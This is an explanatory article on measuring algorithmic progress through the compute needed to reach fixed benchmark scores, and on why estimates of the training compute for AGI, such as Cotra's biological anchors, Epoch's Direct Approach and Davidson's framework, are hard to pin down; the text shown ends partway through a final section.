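# Measuring algorithmic progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score, and why the compute needed to train AGI is hard to estimate

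## Effective compute and the quantity forecasters want to know

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in training methods, model architectures or data that lowers the computation needed to train a model with a given capability. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a test score and finding how much computation developers needed to reach it in successive years. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly two- to sixfold a year.

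Forecasters care about such figures largely because they want to know when developers could train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. That date depends on how much computation training AGI would take and how fast that amount is falling. Nobody can measure either, so forecasters use the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark score as a stand-in. Whether it is a good stand-in is a fairly precise question, but stating it requires some definitions.

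### Training compute, benchmarks and loss

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Here it always counts operations; the speed of a chip, in operations per second, is a separate matter. The training compute of a model is the total FLOP that its developers used to train it. For language models there is a convenient approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use:

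C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training procedure calculates a correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. By February 2026 the largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the compute of the most demanding models had been growing about fivefold a year.

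Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Many measurements of algorithmic progress cover only pretraining.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. ImageNet, which was used in early work on algorithmic progress, is a collection of photographs that a model must sort into categories, and the score is the share it sorts correctly. Benchmarks for language models contain exam questions, math problems or programming tasks.

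Pretraining loss is another yardstick, which measures how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight every time, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale, is 8, the uncertainty of a fair eight-sided die. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent. Pachocki also treats prediction as equivalent to compression, since text that a model predicts well takes less space to store.

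The test text must be text the model did not see in training. OpenAI, for example, used a fixed set taken from its own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss is also an incomplete measure because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

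Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and a formula fitted to that regularity is a scaling law. Ho and colleagues start from one that has this form (with the constants renamed here):

L = E + p/N^α + q/D^β

L is the loss, and E, p, q, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results of many training runs. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size and shrinks as N grows. The third is the error due to limited data and shrinks as D grows. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a given compute budget can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more, and some division of the budget gives the lowest loss. Plotting that lowest loss for each budget gives a curve of performance against training compute. Bengio and colleagues report that such relationships have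 held across six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of model size. They add that scaling laws are empirical regularities and may break down outside the range where they have been observed.

### Compute to threshold

A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains algorithmic progress using a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. For a given set of methods, capability rises with compute. Better methods shift the curve to the left, which means the same capability takes less training compute. The same compute also achieves more capability, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress in both ways.

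A good reason to measure algorithmic progress in compute rather than benchmark points is that points are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observe that a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, although both are five points. The first cuts errors about 500-fold, and the second cuts them by less than half. There is also no obvious way to convert points on one benchmark into points on another, whereas a FLOP is the same unit on every benchmark.

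Let F_b(t), the compute to threshold, be the least training compute needed to reach a chosen score on benchmark b with the methods of year t. "Methods" includes the data and how developers prepare it. F_b(t) counts only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

The least compute needed is hard to measure in practice, because developers seldom try to minimize the compute used to reach an old score. The models on record that reached it therefore give only an upper bound on F_b(t). The rate of progress also depends on the score chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that the compute needed for image classification halved every 7.7 months for a threshold of 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for a threshold of 88%. The label b must therefore specify both a benchmark and a score, and a rate of progress "on ImageNet" is incomplete without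 the score.

The algorithmic efficiency of year t, relative to a base year t0, is the ratio

A_b(t) = F_b(t0) / F_b(t)

Suppose that a certain score took 10^24 FLOP in the base year and takes 10^23 FLOP two years later. Then A_b is 10. Spread evenly over two years, that is a yearly factor of √10, or about 3.2. Many authors give a halving time instead, and the conversion is short. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the fraction left after m months is g^(−m/12). Setting this equal to one half and solving for m gives

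halving time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln g

With g = 3.16 the answer is 7.2 months. Some other values:

| Yearly factor g | Orders of magnitude a year | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 1.70 | 2.1 |

The conversion makes it easier to compare sources that use different units. For language models between 2012 and 2023, Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a halving time of 8.4 months, or a factor of about 2.7 a year. The Epoch AI post's best guess for recent progress, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That interval corresponds to halving times from a year down to about two months, so even the rate of recent progress is very uncertain, before any attempt to estimate the compute needed for AGI.

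### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute = A(t) × C

Effective compute is measured in base-year FLOP. In the example above, A is 10, so a run of 3×10^25 FLOP with the later methods counts as 3×10^26 base-year FLOP. A developer with only the base-year methods would have needed 3×10^26 FLOP to get an equally good model.

That last statement assumes that the factor of ten also holds for much larger runs. The factor came from runs of 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and the example applies it to a run hundreds of times larger than the 10^23 run. This is legitimate if the new methods shift the whole curve to the left by the same distance, so that the old and new curves are parallel when compute is on a logarithmic scale, but they may not be parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues,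 presents evidence that measured savings depend strongly on the size of the run and on the older method chosen for comparison.

Hernandez and Brown, whose retraining experiments on ImageNet supplied an early measurement of A, also gave an early definition of effective compute. They defined its growth between 2012 and 2018 as the increase in compute that would have been needed to scale up 2012 models until they matched 2018 models, with more parameters, enough extra data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The compute used in the largest experiments grew about 300,000-fold over that period. Multiplying this by their efficiency factor of 25 for the same years gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. They called the calculation speculative, and it is, because it applies a factor measured on one image benchmark to systems that played games and processed language.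 The concept has nevertheless become standard. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, includes an "algorithmic multiplier" that converts training compute into effective compute.

Forecasters also like effective compute because it comes apart into pieces with different causes. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which builds a forecasting model around the concept, writes it for the largest training run as

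effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here is algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar reflects the quality and price of chips, and the last factor is the training budget. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

These growth rates are logarithmic (for example, in orders of magnitude a year), so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the yearly factors. If physical compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude, from chips and budgets together) and software improves threefold (0.48), effective compute grows fifteenfold (1.18). Bengio and colleagues cite a range of twofold to sixfold for software, which would put the total between tenfold and thirtyfold.

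The growth rate of the software term is also a sum. Ho and colleagues treat better methods as if they enlarged the model and the dataset, so the "effective" values of N and D grow exponentially over time. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. If parameter efficiency and data efficiency each double every 16 months, effective compute from better algorithms doubles every 8 months.

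The identity is true by definition and does not imply that its terms are independent. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute budgets of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, and suggest that this growth may account for much of what earlier studies recorded as algorithmic progress over time. If so, a forecaster who assumes constant budgets cannot keep the old software term unchanged and just drop the other terms.

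### The training requirement for AGI

Forecasters want to know F_AGI(t), the training compute that would suffice to train AGI with the methods of year t. Suppose experts in 2020 had received a very large amount of compute, with roughly two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. Davidson defines F_AGI(2020) as the amount with which they could have trained AGI. Davidson's framework assumes that such an amount exists and that later software progress only reduces it. It sets aside the possibility that AGI requires an idea that no amount of compute could replace.

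Given that assumption, developers can train AGI once the compute of the largest run, C(t), reaches F_AGI(t). Define A_AGI(t) = F_AGI(t0)/F_AGI(t), just as for a benchmark. The condition C(t) ≥ F_AGI(t) is then the same as

A_AGI(t) × C(t) ≥ F_AGI(t0)

The left side of the inequality is effective compute, and the right side is a fixed target in base-year FLOP. A is the efficiency factor computed from F_AGI. An efficiency factor measured on ImageNet or a text-prediction test can replace it only if the two happen to be equal.

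The growth rate of A_AGI considerably affects how soon effective compute reaches a given target. Suppose the target is five orders of magnitude above the largest run of the base year (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic) and physical compute grows fivefold a year. If A_AGI triples every year, effective compute reaches the target in about 4.3 years. It takes 5.7 years if A_AGI grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and 2.9 years if it grows tenfold. If the growth of physical compute slowed, the time needed would depend even more on A_AGI.

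For a modest benchmark score, a researcher can train models with old and new methods and count the FLOP each needs. This cannot be done for AGI, because no training run has yet produced it. Even a successful run would give only an upper bound on the compute needed in that year, and the compute needed in the base year would remain unknown. Hernandez and Brown faced a milder version of this problem when they initially considered defining effective compute by what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute. They dropped the idea because the answer was "unobservable".

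What remains observable is F_b. Its connection with F_AGI is easiest to see through the ratio R(t) = F_AGI(t)/F_b(t), the number of times more compute AGI would take than the benchmark score. From the definitions,

A_AGI(t) = A_b(t) × R(t0)/R(t)

If R stays constant, the two efficiencies are equal, and the size of R, which nobody knows, does not matter. If new methods help with the benchmark more than with AGI, R rises and A_b overstates progress towards AGI. For example, if F_b falls tenfold, as in the earlier example, but F_AGI falls only threefold, the run of 3×10^25 FLOP still counts as 3×10^26 base-year FLOP on the benchmark, but as only 9×10^25 towards AGI. New methods could also help more with AGI than with the benchmark, and A_b would then understate progress. So a forecaster who wants to infer the fall in F_AGI from the fall in F_b needs some reason to think that R stays roughly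 constant, even though nobody can observe R.

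## Direct estimates of the compute needed to train AGI

A forecaster who had separate estimates of F_AGI for several years could use them instead of a benchmark to calculate how much F_AGI fell. Several researchers have estimated F_AGI for a single year. Ajeya Cotra made the most influential estimate while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and later forecasters borrowed its structure and often its numbers.

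### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods. TAI is AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. It is close to AGI, but not quite the same. Cotra explained in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she had in mind a model that could do almost all the tasks of remote workers. Davidson uses her figures as estimates for AGI.

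The human brain is the only known system with the abilities AGI would need. Cotra's central estimate is that a computer would need about 10^15 FLOP per second to match it. She then set out six hypotheses, or anchors, each deriving training compute from a biological quantity.

The simplest is the lifetime anchor, which supposes that training an AI might take about as much compute as a human brain uses from infancy to peak productivity. That period lasts about a billion seconds, or 32 years, and at 10^15 FLOP per second the brain performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this too low, because AI models learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a human reader about 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Cotra put the median for this anchor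 about three orders of magnitude higher, and admitted that the size of the adjustment was somewhat arbitrary.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, some 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, equivalent to 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. The total is 10^41 FLOP. She expected engineers to need less compute than this, for instance by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of the abilities they want. The AlphaStar run took about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than evolution used each second on these figures.

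Three of the six hypotheses suppose that developers will train a large neural network of the kind in use in 2020. Their formula (with some letters changed to avoid a clash) is

training compute = f × H × K·P^a

Here f is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the amount of experience a person processes in one second. Cotra set it near 10^16 FLOP, ten times the figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. P is the number of parameters. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra thought the model would need to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, so her central guess was 3×10^14 parameters. K·P^a is the number of data points the model needs, given by a scaling law in which a is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point, which is how long it takes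 to find out whether the model did well.

With a short horizon, H lies between 1 and 1,000 seconds, with a geometric midpoint of about 32, and the median number of data points is about 22 trillion. Multiplying 10^16 by 32 and by 2.2×10^13 gives 7×10^30, close to Cotra's reported median of 10^31. A medium horizon means subjective hours or days, and a long one means months or years. The median for the long horizon is 10^38.

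Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The horizon could be long because a transformative model may have to learn new skills efficiently, as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting years. Similarly, a training run might have to let the model spend subjective months mastering a skill before scoring the attempt, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The horizon could also be short, because someone can judge a line of code or a reply to a customer within seconds or minutes, and abilities learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

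Finally, the genome anchor keeps a long horizon but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5×10^8, because evolution searched among genomes and not directly among brains. Cotra was sceptical because the mouse genome is about the same size, so the same reasoning implies that a model able to learn new video games quickly should cost only about $2 million to train, and nobody had such a model in 2020.

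| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Assumed halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | 3 |
| Medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 |
| None of these | higher | 10% | |

These medians include one more adjustment. Cotra reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP had been enough, some company would already have trained such a model. She therefore assigned zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probabilities of those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, which removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

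The weights are Cotra's judgment, and she wrote that they depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". The three anchors with the lowest medians have 35% of the weight together and the medium horizon has 30%, so the midpoint of the combined distribution falls near 10^35 FLOP. That is about a billion times the compute used in the largest training runs of early 2026. The lowest and highest medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart.

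### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, answered Cotra in the essay *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and found two of Yudkowsky's arguments most persuasive.

One objection is that forecasters should not use biological anchors at all. The brain is a single design that evolution happened to reach, and a machine that works differently might need far more or far less computation. The history of such forecasts isn't encouraging either. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

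Yudkowsky also argues that AI advances through unpredictable changes of paradigm, which a smooth yearly improvement cannot represent. If methods have become 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers should be able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with the old methods and about 50 times the compute, but Yudkowsky thought this plainly false.

Alexander's review includes a reply on Cotra's behalf, that even a new paradigm counts as algorithmic progress because it reduces the compute needed for something already possible. For example, a program could in principle play Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, with vastly more compute than exists in the world, and any better program does the same thing with less. This preserves the definition, but if a single idea can reduce the compute needed by a factor of trillions, a yearly rate of the kind Cotra used can't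 be used to predict when the next such idea will come.

So far, events fit Cotra's view better than Yudkowsky's on this point. In a retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds no paradigm change of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The nearest candidate is the arrival in 2024 of models that do much more computation while answering, but he considers this change too small to qualify. He does give Yudkowsky credit for expecting AGI before 2050. Yudkowsky had argued that if the existing paradigm were going to take that long, researchers would find another one first.

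The argument against biological anchors is harder to settle. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted around 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s. But errors can cancel, so even a correct date would be weak evidence about F_AGI. Alexander observes that Cotra's forecast barely changes if one drops every anchor except the human brain with a horizon of hours to days. This answers complaints about nematodes but not Yudkowsky's objection, because the remaining anchor is still a brain. Developments since 2020 support Cotra's assumption that capability would grow with compute, but they are much weaker evidence about whether 10^35 was the right amount.

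### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) that doesn't rely on biology. It uses the Direct Approach, a method by Barnett and Besiroglu, which is based on the idea that a model can do a scientist's written work if nobody can tell its papers from the scientist's. The method estimates how well a model must predict text to pass that test, then uses a scaling law to calculate the compute needed to train it.

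A model's loss can be used to estimate whether it would pass the test. In the scaling law L = E + p/N^α + q/D^β, the excess L − E measures how far the model's text departs from human text. It is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the two apart. The smaller the excess, the more tokens the judge has to read to become confident. Human judges are less efficient than an ideal one, so Epoch multiplies the number of tokens the ideal judge needs by a "slowdown factor".

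Epoch's inputs were these:

- For the scaling law, p = 306, q = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Epoch took the law from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who had fitted it to language models, although their own value for p was about 406.
- For the number of tokens a human judge would need, an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600.
- For the slowdown factor, a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290.

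On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint for the human judge is about 21,000 tokens, and dividing by 53 gives about 400 for the ideal judge. To go from even odds to 90% certainty, the judge needs evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2, so the excess loss must be about 2.2/400 = 0.0055 per token. The model that achieves this with the least compute has roughly 10^15 parameters and trains on 2×10^18 tokens, so 6ND is about 10^34 FLOP.

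Epoch regards such figures as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating scientists so closely. It therefore shifted its whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying each value's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. The example's 10^34 FLOP becomes about 3×10^31. Epoch also lowered the probability of small requirements, since a run of 10^25 FLOP had not produced TAI. The requirement assumes 2023 algorithms.

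The result is extremely sensitive to the number of tokens the judge needs. In the scaling law, the minimum compute is proportional to the excess loss raised to the power −(1/α + 1/β), which is about −6.5. If the judge needs ten times as many tokens, the required compute rises by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Before the correction by 5/7, the 80% interval for the number of tokens alone spans about 13 orders of magnitude of compute, as much as the medians of Cotra's anchors span. That interval and the slowdown factor both came from a poll of Epoch's staff, and Epoch called its inputs "illustrative and highly speculative guesses". The scaling law, which was fitted to internet text, may also fail to hold for scientific text or at a billion times the compute.

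Adding assumptions about budgets, hardware and algorithms to the model gave a median date of 2029 for TAI, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Epoch presented this as the result of extrapolating trends, not as its considered opinion.

### Davidson's framework and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the compute needed to train AGI, and then estimated how much more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. He calls the difference the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

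The gap matters because it determines how long society has between AI with a large economic effect and AI that can do everything. Davidson first estimated that effective compute in the largest runs would grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year on average, so a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take 8 years to cross. A fuller simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks, gave 12 years. Adding the contribution of AI systems to research and the economy reduced this to 5 years. When Davidson ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was about 3 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years.

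The gap also tends to be smaller when AGI requires less compute. If AGI needs only 100 times the effective compute of today's largest run, and today's AI cannot yet do 20% of tasks, the gap must be less than 2 orders of magnitude. This correlation is one reason the median in the simulations is shorter than the best guess.

Using the same distribution for F_AGI in 2020, Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043 and Cotra's corresponding date was 2053. Davidson's date is ten years earlier because he assumes larger training budgets, includes the help that AI gives to AI research, and allows for the possibility of using very large amounts of compute to run models once they exist.

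Once AI that can do 20% of tasks exists, researchers could in principle also estimate F_AGI by multiplying that AI's observed training compute by the gap. But the size of the gap is unknown, and Davidson describes his guesses about it as weakly informed by evidence from machine learning and biology.

### Where the yearly fall came from

Cotra also needed to estimate how fast the compute requirement would fall after 2020, which the anchors could not tell her. In a passage quoted in Alexander's retrospective, she names Hernandez and Brown as her main source. They found through retraining experiments that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet halved every 16 months. She also cites Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in six domains, which a colleague read as consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

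Cotra then assumed a slower rate. Researchers could work directly on ImageNet, but they could not directly optimise the compute needed to train a transformative model, which would fall only as a by-product of other work. Such a model might also depend on several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving the compute needed to train it might require progress on all of them. She chose the halving times in the table of anchors, between 2 and 3.5 years, and limited the total improvement to between 2 and 5 orders of magnitude.

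The direct estimate therefore already depends on the proxy. In the notation of the previous section, Cotra took A_b from ImageNet and assumed that R, the ratio of F_AGI to F_b, would rise. A halving time of 16 months for the benchmark and 24 months for the transformative model means that R doubles every four years. Cotra had an argument for the direction of the adjustment but acknowledged that she had no data for its size. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

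Epoch's forecast also started from a benchmark rate, the roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Erdil and Besiroglu measured in computer vision. Epoch multiplied this rate by a factor, again taken from a staff poll, to account for the difference between vision and potentially transformative models. The median factor was about 0.66, so Epoch's researchers also expected slower progress towards TAI than on the benchmark. Because both forecasts started from benchmark rates, neither is an independent check on them.

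Attempts to improve on these inputs have mostly kept the same estimate of the compute requirement. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaced some of Cotra's assumptions with results from a forecasting tournament. Participants' predictions relevant to hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency differed substantially from hers. None of the predictions were relevant to the compute needed in 2020, so the institute had to keep Cotra's distribution for it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out another weakness, that her yearly rates were single numbers. The spread in her forecast therefore reflects uncertainty about the requirement but not about how quickly it would fall.

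### How the level and the rate set the date

Let G be the number of orders of magnitude between the effective compute of the largest run and the requirement, and let g be the yearly factor by which effective compute grows. If g is constant, the time until the requirement is met is

years = G / log10(g)

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | g = 2.5 | g = 5 | g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 years | 5.7 years | 3.7 years |
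| 6 | 15.1 years | 8.6 years | 5.6 years |
| 9 | 22.6 years | 12.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 12 | 30.2 years | 17.2 years | 11.1 years |

The last row roughly matches the gap between GPT-3's training compute, somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP. At a rate of 2.5 times a year, a forecaster in 2020 would have expected AGI around 2050, and at 12 times a year, around 2031.

An error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date less when growth is fast. Each order of magnitude adds 2.5 years at the slow rate of 2.5 times a year, and 11 months at the fast rate of 12 times a year. The 7 orders of magnitude between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians add nearly 18 years at the slow rate but only 6.5 at the fast one. The requirement can still change a forecast considerably. A comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of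 AI* reports that an aggressive version of Davidson's model, with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, puts the automation of all tasks in late 2033.

John Crox made this kind of change in a 2025 update of Davidson's model, and Alexander's retrospective relies on that update. With Davidson's settings, the model had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times a year, using Epoch's figures for physical compute (4 to 5 times a year) and algorithms (3 times a year). On a logarithmic scale, roughly half the increase comes from algorithms, which the earlier forecasters had assumed would improve about 1.3 times a year. Alexander gives the overall rates as 3.6 and 10.7 times a year, which would cut the time for effective compute to grow by 6 orders of magnitude from 10.8 years to 5.8.

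The faster growth alone moved full automation to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement, from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP with 2022 methods. He supposed that the best AI of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then used the gap implied by Davidson's central guesses, about 6 orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Lowering the requirement alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, and the average over a range of scenarios, some with slowing investment, was about 2030.

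The model's 2030 date depends heavily on a cut of nearly 4 orders of magnitude in the compute requirement, and not only on having the right growth figures, as Alexander presents it. The cut rests on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in evidence.

### Why the estimates do not form a series

Someone might still hope to measure the fall in F_AGI by putting the published estimates in order.

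| Estimate | Methods assumed | Central requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 2020 | 10^35 |
| Davidson's default setting (2023) | 2022 | 10^36 |
| Crox's update (2025) | 2022 | 2×10^32 |
| Direct Approach (2023), worked example above | 2023 | 3×10^31 |

These estimates don't form a meaningful trend over time. The requirement rises tenfold from Cotra's figure to Davidson's, which would mean that methods had become worse. The two figures for 2022 differ by a factor of 5,000. The requirement falls about 15-fold a year from Cotra's figure to the one for 2023, but almost all of that fall is due to the difference between estimating from brains and estimating from text.

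The compute needed to train AGI can't be measured directly, because there is no agreed example of AGI. Training runs that fail to produce AGI can still suggest a lower bound. If a company trains a model on 10^26 FLOP with the best methods it has, and the model is not AGI, then F_AGI for that year is probably above 10^26. This is the reasoning behind Cotra's cut at 10^23 and Epoch's adjustment at 10^25. But a series of such bounds would only track the size of the largest runs, which rises from year to year while F_AGI falls.

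Specifying "with 2020 methods" adds a further difficulty, because the estimate then refers to a training run that will never happen. Even after AGI exists, nobody will use 10^35 FLOP to train it with 2020 methods just to check the estimate.

A brain-based estimate also starts from quantities that do not change between 2020 and 2026, such as the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second, the number of bytes in the genome, and the time nervous systems took to evolve. Only the adjustment for the quality of current methods, such as Cotra's factor of ten for less efficient designs, depends on the year. A forecaster could repeat the estimate every year with a new adjustment, but the trend would only reflect their impressions of how good AI methods had become.

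When an estimator does revise the figure, it is hard to tell whether the world has changed or only the estimator's judgment. In 2022 Cotra's update brought her median date forward from about 2050 to 2040. The most important reason was that she had come to think AI able to automate AI research would be transformative, even if it could not yet do the rest of science. Such AI might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so shorter horizons looked more plausible, and she gave explicit weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to the size of a brain. She was reassessing what the goal required, and wrote that she had seen little evidence in the previous two years that training for efficient learning took less compute than she had thought. She also corrected her figure for the 2020 price of compute by nearly tenfold, which brought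 the date forward without changing the amount of compute required.

New knowledge can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed that it grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. Developers used the finding to train better models with the same compute, so it was algorithmic progress. But changing only the exponent in Cotra's formula to 1 would raise the estimated compute needed to train a brain-sized model.

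### Models that still assume a requirement

Forecasters still assume that AGI arrives when effective compute reaches some level. Epoch's later model, GATE, sets this level as Cotra did and predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. Others now estimate the level from the performance of existing models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates results on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benchmark measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the coding tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. The paper argues that by 2025 such trends were better evidence about the compute requirement than comparisons with the brain.

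It is hard to know how far to extrapolate. In a summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to its first milestone, or whether any finite one does. That milestone, which comes well before AGI, is an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. The project now also estimates the required effective compute from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

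In a simplified version of the uplift method, one of the forecasters puts present uplift at 2, takes 20 as the level for an automated coder, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The starting point is uncertain. The same forecaster treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound for present uplift, and starting there would lengthen the time to about 44 months. The average estimate of present uplift in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4.

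The three methods gave similar dates, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But each depends on a guess about the time horizon, revenue or uplift that an automated coder would have, so none of them measures the compute requirement directly. The project also notes that effective compute can't be defined without some measure of capability, because one has to decide which models are equally capable before comparing the compute used to train them. Forecasters who once estimated the requirement without reference to AI performance thus now use proxies to estimate both its level and how fast it is falling.

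### What a first agreed AGI would reveal

Suppose experts agreed that a model trained in 2026 on 10^26 FLOP was AGI. Forecasters would then know the compute requirement for 2026, or at least an upper bound on it, but they would still know little about the requirement in earlier years. If it was 10^35 FLOP in 2020, it fell by 9 orders of magnitude in six years, or about 30-fold a year. The fall would be only about 2-fold a year from the lifetime median, 7-fold from the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP, and 100-fold from the long-horizon median. Forecasters could equally well conclude that progress had been extraordinarily fast or that Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP had been far too high.

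Once AGI had been trained, later reductions in the compute needed could be measured directly. If the first training run used 10^26 FLOP and a developer trained an equally capable model a year later on 10^25 FLOP, the reduction would be tenfold. Some of that might come from removing waste in the first run, because a company racing to build AGI has little reason to minimize compute. Researchers could compare the reduction with the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score over the same year, and find out for the first time whether R was changing.

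## The case for using a fixed benchmark instead

Forecasters can't observe how fast F_AGI is falling, so they measure how fast F_b is falling and use that rate instead. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* places questions about AI progress on a continuum. At one end are abstract questions that people ultimately care about but cannot answer, and at the other are concrete questions that they can answer but that may not matter much. Replacing F_AGI with F_b is a long step towards the concrete end. The argument for taking it has four premises:

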